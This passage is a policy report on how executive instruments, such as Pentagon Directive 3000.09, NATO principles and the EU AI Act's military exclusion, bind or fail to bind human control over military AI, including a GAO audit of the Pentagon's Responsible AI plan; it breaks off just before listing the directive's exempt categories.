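# Executive legal instruments for human control over military AI

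## What makes a rule on military AI binding

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, sort intelligence, propose targets and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Many governments have promised, usually in a strategy or a list of ethical principles, that people will keep control over the use of force. An *executive instrument* can turn that promise into a duty. It is any rule that a head of state, a government or a ministry issues under its existing powers, without a new act of parliament.

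Much of what defence ministries publish on AI is *declaratory*, meaning that it states aims or principles but gives no named person a duty that anyone could check. A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is declaratory, since a ministry can put a checkable duty into a strategy or fill a directive with aspirations. Whether a rule binds depends partly on its legal form and partly on its content.

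### From strategy to treaty

The legal forms can be roughly ranked by how binding they are. National systems differ in the details, especially on the role of the courts, so the table gives only the usual position.

| Text | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Can a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy or ethical principles | A ministry, a government or an alliance | Nobody, as a matter of law | The issuer, at any time | Hardly ever |
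| Ministry directive | The ministry's leadership | The ministry's staff and the armed forces | The same leadership, or a superior such as a president | Usually not at the request of an outsider |
| Decree | A head of state, prime minister or minister, mostly in civil-law states | The officials it addresses, sometimes firms and citizens too | The issuer, by a new decree; parliament, by statute | An administrative court can often annul it; military operations tend to escape review |
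| Statute | Parliament | The executive and anyone else within its terms | Parliament | Yes in principle, though secrecy and judicial deference get in the way |
| Treaty | States, by negotiation and ratification | The states that have joined | The parties together | International courts only with the states' consent; national courts only where national law allows |

*The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), a policy note for a commission set up by the Dutch government, divides tools for governing military AI into hard law, which carries legal force, and soft law, which shapes behaviour without strict mandates or enforcement. A ministry directive fits that division badly, because it usually gives a civilian whose house a drone has hit no right to sue, yet it is an order to a colonel, whose career can end for ignoring it. The note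 classes procurement rules as soft law, but a developer has to meet them to win a military contract, whereas a state can disregard a treaty it never joined, even though treaties are hard law.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy is an example of the least binding kind of rule. In it, the allies committed themselves to six principles, among them lawfulness, reliability and "governability", which includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy describes these principles as a baseline for allies. The closest it comes to imposing a duty is a statement that NATO will conduct "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. No official is responsible for these assessments, and no standard defines what is appropriate. The revised 2024 strategy lists nine desired outcomes, such as a growing range of standards and assessment templates, but does not assign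 responsibility for them or set deadlines.

Such texts can still be useful. Persi Paoli and Afina argue that principles agreed at a high level shape planning documents, training and engineering requirements, and guide officers where there is no formal law. But they add that somebody has to build the principles into daily work, for instance through an ethics board that reviews projects at the concept stage. That takes a further decision by someone with authority, which can be issued as a directive.

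The main American example is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The deputy secretary of defense approved the directive in January 2023, replacing the 2012 version. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, published an annotated edition of the new one that calls it the first major policy update since then. So a rule that one official can replace may still last a decade. The White House can also demand a quick revision. In 2026 it told the department to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) in the law and policy journal Just Security.

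Decrees differ from directives mainly in being public legal acts. In France, for example, a claimant with a sufficient interest can ask the highest administrative court to annul a decree that conflicts with statute. The court then checks whether the executive exceeded its powers, which is different from ordering an army to apply the decree in the field.

A ministry cannot change a statute on its own, but a statute takes a long time to adopt. A US Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Those rules do not bind anyone until both chambers pass the text and it becomes law.

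Treaties rank highest among these instruments. General treaties on the conduct of war already apply to AI, but no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June 2026, continues more than a decade of the group's work on the loss of human control over force. Persi Paoli and Afina's first reason for studying instruments that rank below treaties is that new treaties are difficult to negotiate in the present political climate.

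### Why defence runs on executive instruments

The simplest reason a rule on military AI is binding is command authority. A minister who wants engineers to test a weapon before soldiers receive it can order the test without any new legal power, and the people who must comply already have a duty to obey.

Secrecy is another reason ministries may prefer directives to legislation. Parliaments mostly legislate in public, and ministries do not want to publish test results, target criteria or rules of engagement (the orders that specify when troops may fire). A ministry can keep a directive or its annexes classified. Persi Paoli and Afina accept that states may withhold their doctrine on AI, and suggest that they release an unclassified summary. This helps, but outsiders have to trust that the summary matches the original.

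Executive rules can also be changed quickly. In October 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a directive to speed up the military's counter-drone work. A spokesperson for the responsible task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The following month Hegseth issued a corrected version of recent guidance on approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Few legislatures could amend a text that fast, but the same speed allows a minister to remove a safeguard within weeks.

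The European Union's civilian AI law, the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), excludes AI systems where and in so far as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion, in Article 2(3), applies to armies and private contractors alike. It also covers systems that have not been placed on the EU market but whose output is used in the Union exclusively for those purposes. Negotiators settled the exclusion only in the final stages of their talks, according to the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog. The Act's first overhaul, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed other parts of Article 2 but left the third paragraph as it was.

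*Recital 24* of the Act gives two reasons for excluding military AI. National security remains the responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties, and public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force and other military activities. The first reason concerns who has the power to legislate and is hard to dispute. The second is weaker as a practical matter, since it relies on international law, the level at which states find it hardest to agree on anything new. In the meantime, regulating military AI falls to national governments, mostly to their defence ministries.

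The word "exclusively" also matters for products with both military and civilian uses. Under the recital, a company that sells the same image-recognition system to the police and the army must comply with the Act, but the army's use of it is exempt. If the police borrow a military system, the Act applies to their use. The European Commission describes the exemption as one for systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes, which is narrower than the law itself, because the law also exempts an ordinary civilian model while an army uses it for defence.

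### Weapons, decision support and the loop

The US Department of Defense defines an *autonomous weapon system* as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition is also used in wider debate. It includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override in time to prevent unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

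Academics and journalists more often speak of a loop:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not strike until a person has chosen the target.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody steps in after activation.

Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one.

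The same weapon can fall under different labels depending on how it is operated. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement, which puts a human *in* the loop. The official definitions partly reflect this difference, since the autonomous category depends on what a weapon *can* do and the semi-autonomous one on what the military *intends* it to do. The department also counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous. Even so, a ministry that regulates only "autonomous weapons" has to specify whether it means the capability or how troops actually use it.

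Groups of targets pose a similar difficulty. Under the US definitions, an operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" for a semi-autonomous weapon, but not a general class such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance found it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one at a time, and it is uncertain how far the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for what followed.

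A *decision-support system* is software that proposes targets or actions to a person who formally decides. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), armed forces now use such systems throughout armed conflict, mostly before the use of force, in planning, targeting and evaluation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares how these systems and autonomous weapons each affect the decision to use force.

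Decision-support software formally leaves every decision to a person, but that person may not have time to audit the case for a strike. In a scenario published in 2026 by The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, a commander receives a target recommendation from a coalition partner's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. Partner analysts whom the commander has never met built the supporting intelligence over sixteen hours. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of them. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC objected to tools that "hinder or replace" human decision-making, because humans, not the system, must comply with the law. A rule limited to weapon systems, such as Directive 3000.09, can fail to cover this software.

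An older duty is the *Article 36 review*. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, obliges each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own directives. The article is legally binding on parties, but it does not specify who conducts the review, by what method, or whether anyone outside the ministry sees the result, and it does not address human control as such. The Cove describes a dispute among lawyers over whether a decision-support system needs a fresh review each time its developers update, retrain or replace the model. A review done at purchase may be a poor guide to the software that troops are using two years later.

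### Official wordings for human control

*Human control* is this report's general term for human authority over the use of force by AI-enabled systems. Governments deliberately use different terms for it.

Under the American standard, the people who command or operate an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The requirement applies primarily to design. A weapon can meet it by giving people the opportunity to exercise judgment, while training, doctrine and the law of war govern whether they do so. The requirement does not demand constant control. "Appropriate" has no agreed definition, and the vagueness is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. This is a fair argument,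 since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles needs a different kind of supervision from a drone that searches a town for people. But someone must then decide the right level for each weapon, and the phrase does not specify who.

As quoted in The Cove, a mandatory British ministry directive of 2024 refers to "appropriate human oversight", while the policy documents around it refer to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". These terms differ in meaning, since a person can oversee a process without being able to stop it, and can be involved in a strike without controlling it. Whichever term applies, the outcome depends mostly on the official who assesses the context.

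NATO's principle reads "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply". The first half closely resembles an AI ethical principle the Pentagon adopted in 2020, under which "DoD personnel" will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care. Under NATO's version, the allies will develop and use AI applications with such judgment, but nobody in particular is named to exercise it. The second half concerns responsibility, which is different from control, since a NATO member could hold a commander fully accountable for a strike the commander had no practical chance to prevent.

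Outside these governments, "meaningful human control" has become the main rallying phrase, and forty-two states endorsed it in a joint statement in September 2025. Just Security considers it as ambiguous as the American wording, while The Cove describes it as a substantive legal proposal with consequences for procurement, training and authorisation. Both can be right, because the phrase suggests a stricter standard than "appropriate levels", with a minimum below which control no longer counts, but doesn't state that minimum. Without one, a procurement officer cannot test a weapon against either phrase.

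### Seven questions for any instrument

A rule's legal form mainly determines whom it can bind and who can change it. Its other important features depend on how it is drafted. The same seven questions help assess the drafting of a strategy, a directive or a treaty.

1. **Who is bound?** A usable answer names offices, such as a programme manager or a theatre commander. Suppliers are a frequent gap. The ICRC, in its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain*, encourages technology companies to assess how armed forces might use their products, but encouragement creates no duty. A ministry can create one by writing it into the contract.
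2. **Which systems are covered?** The answer has to deal with decision support, with weapons that have several modes, and with software that changes after delivery.
3. **What must be shown about human control?** This means evidence that a reviewer can examine, for example a trial in which trained operators noticed a wrong target and stopped the attack in the time the weapon allows.
4. **Who approves?** An official with the power to refuse has to decide at a fixed point, before development, before fielding or before use.
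5. **Who may waive or change the rule?** A *waiver* is a decision by a named official to set a requirement aside in a particular case. Wartime creates pressure for exceptions, and a rule without a procedure for them invites officials to make them informally.
6. **What is recorded and reported?** Without a record of approvals, waivers and failures, neither an inspector nor a parliamentary committee has anything to examine.
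7. **What follows a breach?** Possible consequences include withdrawal of the weapon, disciplinary action, or a report to someone outside the chain of command.

A typical strategy sentence is "humans will remain in control of the use of force". "Humans" indicates who should hold control, but not who has to secure it. It could mean the operator, the commander, the minister, or the engineer who set the weapon's parameters a year earlier. "The use of force" only partly defines the scope. It covers the moment of firing, but quite possibly not the program that drew up the target list that morning. "In control" comes nearest to a full answer because it describes a result. But it provides no test, so two honest officials could disagree about whether the Australian commander with ninety seconds was in control.

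The sentence contains no approval requirement. "Will remain" allows no exceptions, but the ministry that published the sentence can drop it from the next edition without explaining why to anyone. It also doesn't require anyone to keep a record. Because it gives no particular person a duty, no particular act would breach it, and there is nothing to attach a consequence to.

Using "appropriate levels of human judgment" or "meaningful human control" in the sentence makes the third answer somewhat more precise but leaves the other six unchanged. Those have to come from the provisions around the phrase, and strategies often have no such provisions.

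## Why strategies stay declarations: the Pentagon's Responsible AI plan, 2020 to 2026

The U.S. Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. By mid-2022 it had a plan that assigned 64 tasks to particular organisations, and it later added yearly completion targets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 14 October, that almost half the tasks were unfinished. The plan is a useful case because it changed less than its drafters intended, even though it had much of what strategies usually lack.

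### From five principles to 64 lines of effort

The secretary of defense adopted the principles in a memorandum. Each is an adjective with a sentence or so of explanation:

- *Responsible*: personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation.
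- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them.
- *Governable*: engineers design systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off a deployed system that misbehaves.

The principles "responsible" and "governable" relate most directly to human control, but neither specifies who must show that an operator could switch off a given weapon in time.

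In May 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed the principles and set six "foundational tenets" for applying them: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a wider Responsible AI "ecosystem", and the AI workforce. Of these, requirements validation matters most for weapons, because it means writing the principles into the specifications a system has to meet. *Responsible AI* became the department's name for the approach. In March 2022 *Putting Principles into Practice*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described the department as still struggling with how to institutionalise it.

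The Pentagon responded in June 2022 with the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (the Pathway), which grouped 64 "lines of effort" under the six tenets. According to GAO, a new central office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), provides guidance and policy, while the department's components (the armed services, commands and defence agencies) carry out the lines assigned to them and have to find the money and experts themselves. One of the first lines they completed was to appoint or hire Responsible AI leads.

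Outside experts mostly reserved judgment on the Pathway. When DefenseScoop asked for reactions in 2022, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it "the right next step", while the think-tank researcher Megan Lamberth wanted to see how it worked in practice. Her caution suited the plan's design, because the 64 lines of effort were meant to produce tools, processes and resources. Completing them all would have given the department better means of judging a weapon, but it would still have needed someone with the duty to do so.

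### What the auditors found in 2026

A Senate committee asked for the audit in its report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025. GAO worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026, using the CDAO's records, interviews with officials and a survey of ten components.

GAO found that the CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines as incomplete in April 2026. The other 35 make up 54.7 percent of the total. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this figure with the goals in the department's management plan of 56, 76 and 84 percent by the end of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, respectively.

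| End of fiscal year (30 September) | Target | Lines this requires, of 64 | Completed by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 56% | 36 | 35 |
| 2025 | 76% | 49 | 35 |
| 2026 | 84% | 54 | 35 |

The last row is provisional, because the fiscal year still had five months to run. The other two deadlines had passed. Unless the CDAO reopened lines it had already counted as finished, it missed the 2024 target too, even if by only one line.

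A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, and CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, a permanent working-level group where components have compared problems since May 2021. CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news report on the audit, says that officials from four components ran into difficulties during this gap that they thought the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to obtain other components' practices while building its own governance structure. The council has resumed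 meeting, but it has no charter setting its members' responsibilities or how often they meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

GAO surveyed the ten components about one AI use case each, and the cases included automatic target recognition. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, four respondents said no requirement for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Four had not identified their system's operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven expected monitoring.

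The components reported more progress on governance than on specifications. All had taken at least one governance step, nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. CDAO officials knew of 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so the survey covered less than 3 percent of them. The survey also ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, when the council was dormant or had only just resumed, and some answers may have changed since. Even in a sample this small, a respondent who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system's outputs is worrying, because somebody has to notice that a system is misbehaving before an operator can switch it off.

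GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email. Both recommendations remained open in late October 2026, and GAO set no date for completing them.

### Unclear owners and undefined terms

On paper the lines of effort had owners, but the authority of the office in charge, the CDAO, was less clear. The CDAO merged four older organisations in February 2022, and Hicks ordered officials to issue a chartering directive setting out its powers by 1 June of that year. In an evaluation of how the CDAO governs AI, the DoD Inspector General (2024) found that the directive and the instruction meant to implement it were still in draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a staff shortage in the office that handles such documents.

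In the meantime, more than 60 authoritative documents still named one of the four abolished organisations as their owner, and the new drafts dealt with only six of them. An officer checking who was responsible for a rule could find an office that no longer existed. In late 2024 Federal News Network reported that an administrative agency was reviewing the overdue directive and that the CDAO did not control the process. GAO cites the directive as the source of the CDAO's policy role, so the department has since issued it, but the CDAO ran the Pathway for more than two years without it.

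The inspectors also criticised the overdue implementation plan for the department's 2023 data, analytics and AI adoption strategy, which is separate from the Pathway. The plan was still a draft in June 2024. The CDAO replied that the delay did no harm because staff were already following guidance it had circulated by email, and argued that the guidance did not need a signature because the strategy had one. Unsigned guidance may be enough for a working group that already wants to cooperate, but a Navy programme manager with a budget and a delivery date has less reason to treat it as an order. The CDAO later supplied a finished plan, and the inspectors closed the recommendation.

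GAO had found a similar gap in an earlier audit of the AI workforce. DefenseScoop reported that Pentagon leaders had "not assigned responsibility to the organizations necessary" to define who belongs to that workforce. In August 2024 the department promised to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish the work. A year later it had sent GAO no further information. Without those labels, the department cannot easily tell whether a component has anyone able to do the tasks the Pathway assigns to it.

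Unclear ownership is the best-documented cause of delay before 2025, but its link to the Pathway is indirect. The inspectors evaluated AI policy in general, and Responsible AI was a small part of their evaluation. They wrote only that the department "may not be effectively implementing" AI, and they did not trace any unfinished line of effort to the missing directive.

The evidence on undefined terms is thinner. The DoD Inspector General recommended that the department define its key AI terms, and described a dispute that arose without definitions. The CDAO was responsible for "digital infrastructure" and the chief information officer for information systems, but the two offices disagreed about what infrastructure meant, particularly for cloud systems that include AI. This raised fears of overlapping duties and budgets. The case shows that an undefined term can keep two offices in dispute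 for months, but it had nothing to do with the use of force. GAO's survey is more relevant to a phrase like "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Four of ten respondents could not point to any requirement that matched the tenets, which suggests that nobody had translated the tenets into terms an engineer could test. However, some of those systems may have been older than the Pathway, or carried so little risk that nobody saw the need.

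### Counting tasks, and the power to refuse

The CDAO tracked how many lines of effort were complete, but according to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that it had no metrics for whether Responsible AI was taking hold. The completion rate counts a memorandum the same as a working test method. Some of the output was substantial, including the publicly available software for testing AI, frameworks for evaluating it, and guidelines on generative AI that the CDAO listed in a 2024 statement. But the rate does not show whether any programme manager redesigned or dropped a system because of this work. A better measure would be, for example, the number of fielded systems whose operators have stopped a wrong action in a realistic trial.

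Auditors can unintentionally reinforce the habit. In 2022 GAO asked the department for a more comprehensive AI strategy, and it marked the recommendation as implemented after the CDAO issued the 2023 strategy. The Inspector General also closed a recommendation after receiving the finished guidance. Both were right to do so because they had asked for a document, but this means a ministry can clear part of its audit record by publishing more strategy documents.

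GAO attributes the plan's troubles mainly to weak collaboration and too few staff. The department's own guidance suggests another problem, that nobody working on Responsible AI had the power to stop a programme. The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, one of the Pathway's main products, offers what the office calls a "voluntary process". Its guidance on AI readiness turns the principles into self-assessment questions, such as "Is there a clear line of accountability for AI-generated outputs and decisions?", and a programme manager can answer no and still proceed.

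This is an inference from the texts, since neither watchdog describes a case in which the Responsible AI staff objected to a system and were overruled. But it fits the survey, in which four components had not identified the operational risks of their chosen system. A voluntary toolkit gave nobody the power to hold those systems back until the risks were identified. The department has written a stronger rule in Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons.

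### Lost staff and the test office

The seven empty posts in the Responsible AI Division do not necessarily mean that seven people left, because some may never have been filled. The loss of staff across the department is clearer. Defense One (2026) reported that about 110,000 civilians, some 14 percent of the total, left within roughly a year of Pete Hegseth becoming defense secretary. New hiring for exempted jobs reduced the net loss to just over 10 percent.

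The best-documented cuts were to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work before troops receive them. Although it is not an AI office, it oversees trials under realistic conditions for the weapons on its list, and such trials would be the hardest test of a promise of human control. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that on 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" immediately and to reduce its workforce. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 posts.

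Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office.

The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 the year after. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. Lost staff cannot explain all of this drop, because some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. GAO reported a greater risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not report a confirmed case.

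In his memorandum, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and promised a more lethal, ready and efficient force. In an August letter, senators complained that the department had offered no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress had told the test office to report within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act on how the reorganisation affected its work, but the report had not arrived by May 2026.

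Hegseth's order told the test office to drop its "non-statutory" functions, those that no statute required. Any safeguard that rests on executive authority alone could be cut the same way. The office's formal mandate does not include oversight of "middle tier" programmes, which use a fast route for buying weapons that skips several of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office covered 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. In its letter to Congress, GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that such programmes get some oversight. The test office has core duties set in statute, which limits how far a secretary can shrink it. The Responsible AI council, which lacks even a charter, has much less protection.

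### Changed priorities

CDAO officials told GAO that the council stopped meeting because other work came first, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Both were also attempts to make AI safer, but the officials had moved a small staff to the newest projects, and routine coordination suffered.

The head of the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The January 2026 AI strategy then prioritized speed, on what GAO calls "a wartime footing".

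The new leadership cannot be responsible for the whole shortfall, because the chartering directive was already two years late in June 2024 and the council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office. The completion figures from April 2026 do not show whether the pace of work changed. Work may have run almost on schedule until September 2024 and then nearly stopped, which would point to changed priorities and lost staff. Or it may have been slow throughout, which would point to unclear authority and a lack of resources.

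### Rivalry, allies and secrecy

Other explanations for declaratory strategies look past a ministry's offices to the interests of the state. The Pentagon's plan supports them unevenly.

One explanation is that governments avoid binding rules because they fear losing an advantage to a rival. This fear is well documented as a motive for speed. Hegseth declared in November 2025 that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle", and said that the department meant to accept more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce risk in operations. That argument has some merit, since soldiers who wait years for a better weapon are in danger too. But there is much weaker evidence that rivalry kept the principles from becoming duties. The department argued in the Pathway that trust in AI would speed its adoption. By that reasoning, competition with China was a reason to finish the 64 lines of effort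 quickly.

Another explanation is that a government publishes principles mainly to reassure allies and the public, and has little reason to act on them afterwards. This is compatible with the plan's ecosystem tenet, which includes cooperation with allies, and with NATO's 2021 principles, which closely follow the Pentagon's. However, a department that only wanted to send a signal would probably not have drawn up 64 tasks and published yearly targets that it might miss. Officials interviewed by the DoD Inspector General complained of slow coordination and staff shortages, which suggests that they were trying to carry out the plan. Signalling may well explain why leaders spent more time announcing principles than staffing the work, but for this plan that is conjecture.

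Secrecy explains what outsiders cannot see better than it explains the department's failures, since the department fell behind even though the principles, the Pathway and the targets were all public. Secrecy did hinder particular tasks. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment, and the test office lost some of the secure workspace that its staff need for classified programmes. The people working on the most sensitive systems may therefore have the least help in checking them. Commercial secrecy has a similar effect. The Air Force reported that it had too little insight into the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. A component cannot meet the "traceable" principle for a model it is unable to examine.

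### The case for flexible principles

Defenders of broad principles can reply that the looseness is deliberate and suits a technology that changes every few months. The Pathway offers some support for this view. ChatGPT made generative AI a mass product five months after the plan appeared, and the CDAO had to produce guidance for systems that its drafters could hardly have had in mind. A detailed rule from June 2022 would probably have covered software that recognises objects in images, and staff would have spent the following year asking for exemptions. The United States similarly defended the word "appropriate" at the United Nations as a standard that varies with circumstances. The department's 2023 strategy likewise directs components to implement it according to their missions, the relevant laws and their own assessment of how mature they are.

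This is a good defence of how the principles are worded, but it doesn't explain the empty posts or a council without a charter. New models don't change who should chair a meeting, how often it should be held, or who may refuse a system that hasn't met its requirements. A ministry can set those rules for years and put the technical standards in annexes that it updates as often as it likes.

Flexible standards also need more expert staff than rigid ones. A clerk can check a fixed limit, but someone who understands both the system and the mission has to decide what is "appropriate" each time. With seven of ten central posts empty, most of that judgment falls to the components. They have their own Responsible AI leads, but they also want their systems in the field. When they assess their own maturity, a loose standard gives an outside reviewer little ground to disagree.

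## United States: the directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The Pentagon staff who promoted Responsible AI could advise a programme manager but could not stop a programme. Directive 3000.09 gives a few senior officials that power. Three of them must agree before certain autonomous weapons enter development, and three must agree again before the weapons reach troops. The directive does not forbid weapons that fire without a person in the loop, although many people, including at least one four-star general, have believed that it does.

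### Ten years between versions

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive in November 2012. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it the world's first policy on such weapons. Michael Horowitz directed the Pentagon office that later rewrote the directive, so he knows it well but also has a stake in how it is judged.

Department rules required leaders to cancel, extend or revise the directive within ten years. When the new version came out in January 2023, Horowitz told reporters that it contained "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. He has since given more substantial reasons for the rewrite: the war in Ukraine had shown how electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted weapons, and many people inside the department wrongly thought that autonomous weapons were prohibited.

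The clarifications mattered because the 2012 process was hard to start. Scharre (2023) explains in *NOTEWORTHY* that a service seeking approval for a weapon did not know which office to ask, and nothing in the procurement process required anyone to check whether a weapon needed approval. The 2023 version directs requests to the under secretary for policy, adds a one-page flowchart and a working group, and calls for programmes to document why a weapon is exempt. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the new text was meant as "a green light to commanders and project managers". He is probably right, although a usable procedure also makes it harder to skip the review by accident.

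### Rules for every covered weapon

The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so many ordinary guided missiles fall under it. It applies from design to use, and to non-lethal as well as lethal force. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and manually guided munitions. In 2023 the U.S. Department of Defense added an exclusion for any system that is not a weapon system, which appears to leave out most decision-support software.

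The central requirement is that a weapon's design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Some of the surrounding rules are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes from the new wording that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without bounds in time and geography. The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and the services must certify that operators have had the necessary training.

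Every covered weapon also needs realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, however the department buys it. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. Any change after the first operational tests requires further testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. The operational test office oversees the standards for realistic trials and directs the testing of later changes. Hegseth's 2025 cuts left that office with far fewer people to apply the directive's testing rules, which did not change.

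The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would work as intended. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The new wording is more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee that a weapon will never fail. The glossary now defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, rather than avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. But the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence or an acceptable level of unintended attacks. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expects to help settle how safe a weapon must be.

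### Senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons outside four exempt categories must undergo senior review twice, in addition to the checks that apply to every weapon.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
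| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Risk | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Staff will monitor changes in data, use and surroundings that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions, and engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
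| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For major programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a weapon for production. Laboratory work, prototypes and experiments come earlier and need no senior approval. But a prototype that troops use in actual operations counts as fielded, as does a weapon bought through the fast "middle tier" route, to which the test office gives limited coverage.

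The four exempt categories are:

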